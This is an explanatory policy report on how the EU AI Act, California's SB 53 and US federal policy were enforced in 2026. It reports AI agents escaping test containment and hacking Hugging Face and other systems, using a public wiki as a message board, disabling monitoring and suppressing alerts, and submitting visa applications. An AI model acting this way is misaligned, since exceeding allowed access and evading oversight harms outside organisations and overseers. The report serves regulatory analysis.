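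OpenAI's interpretation also depends on whether its model is capable of long-range autonomy, for which the company has no definitive test. It relied instead on indirect tests and the judgment of its staff. The Midas Project argued that these could not rule the ability out, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

If this dispute went to court, a judge would have to decide what an unclear promise requires. If a company can decide afterward what its framework means, SB 53's duty to follow the framework requires almost nothing. If judges instead read a framework as an informed outsider would, companies will have to write more precisely or accept the stricter meaning. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action on the allegation seems to have followed. Tyler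 Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law mostly lets a company choose its own plan and requires honesty about it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack and acted alone, the two capabilities at issue in the February dispute. The company was testing experimental models in a supposedly isolated computing environment. Hundreds of agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Holtzclaw (2026) puts their number at 700 in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the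 attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) also reports unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about such activity.

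Anthropic was involved as well as OpenAI. One of its models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations during the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August, while Cornelißen says only that it was the end of August.

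The document was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found it less simple than the title suggested. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described two sets of questions, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. Mätzler infers from the questions that the office expects companies to know already whether their models carry systemic risk, to have drafted their documentation, and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Before August, Mätzler had found the office's approach very cooperative.

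More than 30 companies received the requests. Most were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites. The August requests were therefore partly a way to reach companies the office knew little about. They were not obviously an investigation of the leading laboratories, and by mid-September the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received them.

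The incidents made the Commission's questions more specific. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki in Graz, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The date could matter because the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the longest deadline in the code is 15 days. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the story on 5 September. If OpenAI also waited weeks to tell the AI Office, and if the episode counts as a serious incident, the Commission would have a fairly simple breach to pursue.

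On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. He added that the rules were no longer just "on paper". By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But ENISA is separate from the Commission, and its tests do not appear to be a formal evaluation under the AI Act.

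In October, Henna Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the office sent them requests because it considered the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

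The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company has to commit itself in writing when it answers such questions, and it can be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading answer even if the Commission never proves that it broke a safety duty.

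No formal proceeding or fine seems to have followed. Uuk mentions neither, and describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests. They wanted the Commission to use its full range of powers, including evaluating models, removing them from the market and fining companies. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves, so the EU should become able to verify details such as how much computation a company has used.

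### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Around the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

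The complaint's first main argument is that OpenAI misled people. According to Bonta, the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. In the weeks before the attack, he alleges, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The second argument is that the tests endangered the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still ran them in a flawed environment, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

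Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for removing safeguards from the models it tests. This is the weakest part of the case, at least as a criticism of testing in general, because the EU code requires evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company that removes safeguards for testing needs stronger containment and closer monitoring, and the more serious allegation is that OpenAI lacked both.

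During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. But Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all these incidents, and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

California has sued OpenAI, seeking civil penalties and a court order that would require the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In announcing the suit, the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

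Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company took the problem seriously and had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. He added that it had published technical and independent reports on the incidents, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against their instructions. Holtzclaw reports that in August OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

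Anthropic's incidents support the claim that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but that claim has limits as a legal defence. If every laboratory knew its models might escape, it is harder for any of them to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. The claim also doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI described its precautions inaccurately.

### The suit's reliance on older law

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, under which officials can ask a court to stop conduct that harms or endangers the community as a whole. It does not cite SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the case in the same terms.

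SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a business practice that violates another statute can be unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI violated SB 53 by breaking its published framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the state could use that violation to support its claim. Bonta's allegations that the company ignored its own policies and misled the public closely resemble these two violations.

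Three proven violations of SB 53 would cost a company at most $3 million. But if SB 53 does support the claim, a judge could use it as the written standard and order changes in how OpenAI tests its models under the older laws. Such an order could matter far more to the company than the penalties.

If the suit does not rely on SB 53, it is little evidence of the law's value. California would have responded to the most prominent AI incident so far with laws it already had, and could have brought the same case if Newsom had also vetoed SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack, a gap that Senator Wiener calls a mistake. The main reason is probably the law's narrow definition of an incident. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, in most cases death or injury,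 and accounts of the break-in mention neither.

The fourth kind, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, might cover a different event. Boone reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If they did this by deceiving the company, outside a test meant to provoke deception, and in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. A case about that deadline would test SB 53 much more directly than the Hugging Face case.

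Under SB 53, the state also did not get the information it most needed. Bonta learned of the 80 losses of control by investigating OpenAI, and is still trying to get the details. A broader duty to report incidents would have required the company to send many of those details without a subpoena. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

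### Attorneys general in other states

State prosecutors can act against a developer without a frontier AI law, and some in Republican-led states acted before California did. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI by the beginning of May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). In June he also filed a civil suit under the state's consumer protection statute and the common law, the rules judges have developed through earlier cases.

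Four of the ten claims in Florida's suit against OpenAI concern deceptive and unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The others allege negligence, a defective product, fraud and public nuisance. Florida also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Among other things, the state is asking the court to stop the company from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

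Florida and California both accuse OpenAI of deception and of creating a public nuisance, but Florida's case is about ChatGPT as a consumer product, while California's is about experimental models that the company had not released. Boone reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on children and vulnerable adults. Those suits are evidence that American states are willing to take AI companies to court over safety in a broad sense, but because they rely on general law, they do not show that states enforce rules on catastrophic risk.

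Other officials may also be investigating the hacking incidents. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* calls Bonta the "latest", which implies that someone subpoenaed OpenAI before him. If officials from both parties were investigating, OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss the investigation as a political attack from one state, and there would be less reason to think that only Democratic states care about the risks of advanced models. The Florida suit is only partial evidence of concern in both parties, because protecting children from chatbots has been popular with voters of both parties and people can support it without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

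### Incident reports as evidence

A law based mainly on disclosure can work without penalties if companies report what goes wrong and officials act on the reports. The number of incident reports would therefore help show whether such a law is working, but California's first official summary is not due until 2027. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere, but so far outsiders can see little of the reporting system.

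OpenAI's 100 notices went to outside organizations, and one incident can affect several of them. The more than 80 losses of control it admitted happened in tests, and many may have caused no harm outside the company. Neither figure is a count of reports under SB 53. If the first state summary lists only one or two incidents for 2026, the contrast with OpenAI's own figures would strongly suggest that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that companies are underreporting.

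### How real the enforcement is

Supporters of the rules can point to how quickly both authorities acted. The AI Office questioned more than 30 companies in its first month with enforcement powers, and it went back to OpenAI and Anthropic when their voluntary disclosures were not enough. California went from a subpoena to a lawsuit in less than seven weeks. Enforcement can burden a company even without a fine. OpenAI has had to explain itself to officials in Europe and the United States, and a court could order it to change how it tests models.

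Sceptics can argue that the record consists of letters and a lawsuit that no court has tested. The Commission has threatened recalls but has not announced a formal evaluation of any model. Bonta's case was less than three weeks old in early December, and its outcome is uncertain because it applies general laws to an unusual kind of harm. It is also unclear whether regulators prompted OpenAI's new safeguards. The company announced them in August, before California's investigation and before the Commission's questions about the incidents became public. The attack and the embarrassment it caused could explain the safeguards equally well.

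The sceptical view is more accurate for SB 53 than for the EU's rules. The AI Office has begun enforcing the AI Act, though so far it has only used its powers under the Act to gather information on particular companies. The lack of a fine after four months means little, because the Commission must complete other steps before it can impose one. California has been able to enforce SB 53 for eleven months, but no public case is clearly based on it. The state's lawsuit is a serious attempt to hold a frontier developer responsible for unsafe testing, but the evidence so far suggests that it relies on much older laws.

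## How developers have responded to the rules

Developers have responded to the new rules mostly by signing commitments and publishing frameworks. These steps are easy for outsiders to see, but they need not change how a company builds and tests its models. Suppose Heron's developer signs the EU code and publishes a framework that promises tests by outside experts. If it then hires such experts for the first time, its conduct has changed, but the law did not cause the change if the developer had already decided to hire them to reassure its customers.

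### Who signed the EU code

The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. For many of them, signing has little to do with catastrophic risk because the safety chapter does not apply to their models. The list has shrunk since August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 names.

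Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, as Jackson (2025) reported in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either.

Companies that dislike the EU's code of practice may still sign it because signatories can expect easier supervision. Google signed, but its executive Kent Walker warned that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI" (quoted by CryptoRank). xAI accepted the part on safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta had already called the emerging code unworkable. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according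 to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), but Meta's refusal to sign is good evidence that a large American company could decline.

### The frameworks published under SB 53

Anthropic published its plan for complying with California's SB 53 on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic says much of the framework builds on practices it has followed for years. On 30 December, two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) published a framework that it says complies with SB 53.

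On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it must keep under the EU code. The document sets out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks. At the top tier, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI has similar tiers for weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so on the public evidence OpenAI falls short on manipulation. However, the AI Office receives the full framework and may have seen more.

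Anthropic still maintains its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy alongside its compliance document, and OpenAI does the same with its Preparedness Framework. The dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has since named a different document as its framework for California. If OpenAI broke a promise in the Preparedness Framework now, a prosecutor might first have to argue that SB 53 also covers that document, or that OpenAI had misled the public. Companies can therefore put their more ambitious promises in documents that are harder for a state to enforce. They may also make more ambitious promises if a mistake does not risk a fine.

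### What studies of the frameworks found

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks shortly before SB 53 took effect. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores were low partly because the criteria are demanding, but most companies could have scored much higher by borrowing from the others. A framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%.

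Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, a decision that the EU code and the state laws leave to the company. These scores do not measure compliance with the code or SB 53, because the criteria come from other sources.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than developers' frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the experts graded independently. They found that five American developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

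| Company | EU code | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | Refused | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 16% | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No framework | D- |
| Z.ai | Not signed | No framework | D- |
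| DeepSeek | Not signed | No framework | F |
| Mistral AI | Signed | No framework | F |

Signing the code is a poor guide to quality. Mistral signed all of it and had the lowest overall score of the nine companies, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Mistral has not published a framework, but this is not necessarily a breach, because the code requires publication only in some cases. The three Chinese companies have not published frameworks either, and they tell the public less about severe risks than their leading American rivals do.

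Developers have also revised their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of frameworks from seven developers. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, which made many frameworks longer.

Zhu then checked whether readers could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of changes, readers could not tell from the account what had changed and in which direction. About half of these changes were mentioned only in general terms, and the rest were left out. The share was 60% in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five revisions after, but eight revisions are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded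 the changes independently. The codings also often differed on whether a change counted as announced or only partly announced, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures.

Much of this silence may be lawful, because SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework but not to list every commitment it has altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list by law. This would be an improvement and would take little effort, since a marked-up copy of the old text would supply most of the list.

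Developers have loosened some of their central promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind in version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The companies made these changes at about the same time as they were publishing more under the new laws.

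### The Brussels effect and the California effect

A company that sells in many places can follow each government's rules separately or apply the strictest ones everywhere. If separate versions cost more, a large market's rules spread even if no other government adopts them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The political scientist David Vogel had earlier named the California effect after the state's strict car emission standards, which other states and car makers came to follow.

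Bradford lists five conditions for the Brussels effect, and AI developers fit them unevenly:

- **A large market.** The EU is too valuable for most leading developers to abandon.
- **The capacity to enforce.** The AI Office has strong powers on paper but has so far used them only to gather information.
- **Strict rules.** The code is stricter than the state laws, particularly on independent evaluation.
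- **A target that cannot move away.** The EU's duties depend on where a company offers its model, so moving its headquarters achieves nothing. But a developer can leave Europe out of a release.
- **A product that is costly to divide.** Training a separate model for Europe would be enormously expensive, but writing a separate report is cheap.

The last condition matters most. If Heron's developer pays outside evaluators to satisfy the EU code, American customers also get a tested model, because they use the same one. Paperwork doesn't carry over in this way, because the developer can give the AI Office a detailed report and Americans a short summary, or release Heron in the United States while still finishing the European documents.

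Companies have also chosen to combine much of the paperwork. Anthropic uses its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the EU code's phrase about being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model with SB 53's list of crimes. Others have made this easier. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template that merges the two sets of duties, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes one format for reports on internal use in California, New York and the EU.

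SB 53 does not mention harmful manipulation, but OpenAI covers it in its California framework because the EU code requires it to. California can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, so combining EU and California documents could in principle let a state prosecutor enforce an EU commitment. In this case the effect is slight, because OpenAI promises so little about manipulation.

The California effect is easier to see among legislatures, because New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53. Some companies have also tried to extend the state rules. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three states' laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

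A developer that accepts one law may still oppose the next. Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" when Newsom signed it, Tech Policy Press reports. That same month, Meta launched an effort to back candidates who are friendly to the technology industry and share its views on AI laws, according to CIO Dive.

### How much the law has changed

Developers' safety frameworks are older than the laws. Companies began to publish them in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry was doing. Widespread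 compliance with a law that copies existing practice is weak evidence that the law changed anything.

The content of the frameworks is a better test, because some revisions closely match a legal duty. The clearest case is Microsoft, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it covered all four risks in the EU code. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers widened their frameworks in 2025, and new research on these risks could also explain the additions.

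Microsoft attributed one revision of its framework to the rules, and that revision made the framework weaker. The company used to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. It now does so at least every twelve months, a change it made "to align with regulatory obligations", according to its change log, as quoted by Zhu. Both the EU code and SB 53 require a review at least once a year. They allow more frequent reviews, but Microsoft seems to have replaced its stricter practice with the legal minimum.

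A revision by xAI is similar, though the company did not explain it. In December 2025, xAI's policy was to release a model only if it lied less than half the time on the MASK honesty test. That limit was very lenient, but an outsider could check it. By June 2026, xAI had replaced it with general "systemic risk acceptance criteria", language that closely resembles the EU code's.

The laws have clearly caused companies to write new documents, and have probably led some to consider more kinds of risk. There is much less public evidence that they have made any company test a model more thoroughly or hold one back. Such changes could be happening without the public knowing, since the AI Office receives reports that are not published. SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies follow their safety frameworks, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, so California depends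 on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find out.

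## How far the US federal government retreated from AI safety

The claim that governments have retreated from AI safety fits the US federal government better than any other Western authority. But a government can retreat by no longer talking about safety, repealing developers' duties, ending its testing of models, or refusing to discuss the dangers with other countries. The Trump administration has gone much further on some of these than on others, and in 2026 it partly changed course.

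### What officials said in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order, whose title included the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Three days later, he signed an order titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Earlier summits in the series, which began in Britain in 2023, had focused much more on severe risks. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

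The AI Action Plan of July 2025 continued in this direction. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, the three presidential advisers who introduced it, wrote that the AI race "is America's to win" and cited Vance's speech in a footnote. *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (De Bianchi and Lerman, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks.

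But the plan kept more of the earlier safety work than Vance's speech suggested it would. It recommended that the government test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It called for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. It also proposed research on how models work internally and how to control them, on the grounds that developers often can't explain a model's output and that armed forces can't easily rely on a system nobody understands.

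In 2025, the administration clearly retreated from safety in how it talked about AI. It stopped presenting safety as a general aim of AI policy and instead spoke of a short list of national security threats.

### The reporting duty in Biden's order

The revoked order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), had required companies developing sufficiently powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the models' parameters, and what their adversarial tests had found. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, though the department could change these thresholds.

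The order also defined the dangers that made such models a federal concern: powerful cyberattacks, the evasion of human control through deception, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

This order would have required Heron's developer to give the government its test results on pathogens, but the developer could still have released Heron however bad those results were. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never issued a final version. The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists as "now defunct". Congress has not replaced the requirement. California requires quarterly summaries on internal use, which are probably the closest substitute, but they go to a state emergency office that has no intelligence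 agencies to consult.

General federal law still applies to AI developers. In his June 2026 order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Prosecutors could in principle charge a developer, but the main federal hacking law generally requires them to prove intent. That would be difficult if a model had escaped from a test that its developer meant to contain.

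The federal government therefore removed all its binding safety requirements for AI companies, but it had imposed few to begin with. Biden had required some companies to report to the government and had relied on voluntary commitments for almost everything else.

### Testing under a new name

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security", but the renamed centre's main work was to be testing for threats to national security.

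The institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI kept both but renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. By June, the White House was pressing Meta to join them in submitting models for voluntary review, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

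CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the EU code also requires developers to give evaluators such versions. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

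NIST does not break down the total by subject, but the agreements focus on capabilities relevant to national security and are also meant to help officials understand "the state of international AI competition". CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek reflects both purposes. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A safety institute would reasonably run this test under any administration. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, which has more to do with political competition.

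The centre has little money for this work. Congress allotted the original institute up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of what a leading developer spends to train one model. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and CAISI had only recently appointed its current director, Chris Fall, when it announced the May 2026 agreements. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST has since added a separate platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Even so, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier models are exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

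The federal government now tests AI models from more companies than it did under Biden, though for a narrower purpose. Like the institute it replaced, CAISI can't require a company to submit a model or stop a release.

### Mythos Preview and the order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave access to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. The administration could not dismiss the danger from such a model as speculative. The arrangement also left a private company to decide which operators of important systems got help first.

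Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before sale. Trump shelved a draft executive order in May and signed a final one on 2 June. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both texts rule out an FDA-style model, because they forbid officials to read them as authority for a mandatory licence or advance approval.

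The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

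The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to the trusted partners. Summaries often describe this as 30 days before release, but the public may have to wait longer than the partners. Suppose Heron's developer takes part, and plans to give Heron to a group of banks and power companies on 6 September 2027 and to the public on 4 October. Officials could have access from 7 August, 58 days before the public. If Heron were mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with pathogens, it would not be a covered model, because the benchmarks measure only hacking. The developer could still have CAISI test it for biological risks, if the two had an agreement.

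McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* summarizes the change in its title. The order does not contain the word "safety".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is valuable. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. The government has a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on published ones, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

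Officials discussed voluntary release standards with companies in early July (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). They finished the details of the hacking tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the White House invited Anthropic to discuss the tests, and cites another report that it also invited OpenAI and Google. These invitations do not prove that any company has submitted a model. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not tell what participants had agreed to do.

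### The White House accord and the task force

After the summer's hacking incidents, the administration added measures that go beyond the June order. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four parts. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends) and make sure they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator should assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this.

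Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Vance, who had warned in Paris against regulation, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

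In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead it (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its first "action" concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action". It is also planning a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems. But it discussed no new rules at its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Its officials also have no specific penalty to impose, which weakens their warning to companies.

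In early December the six companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

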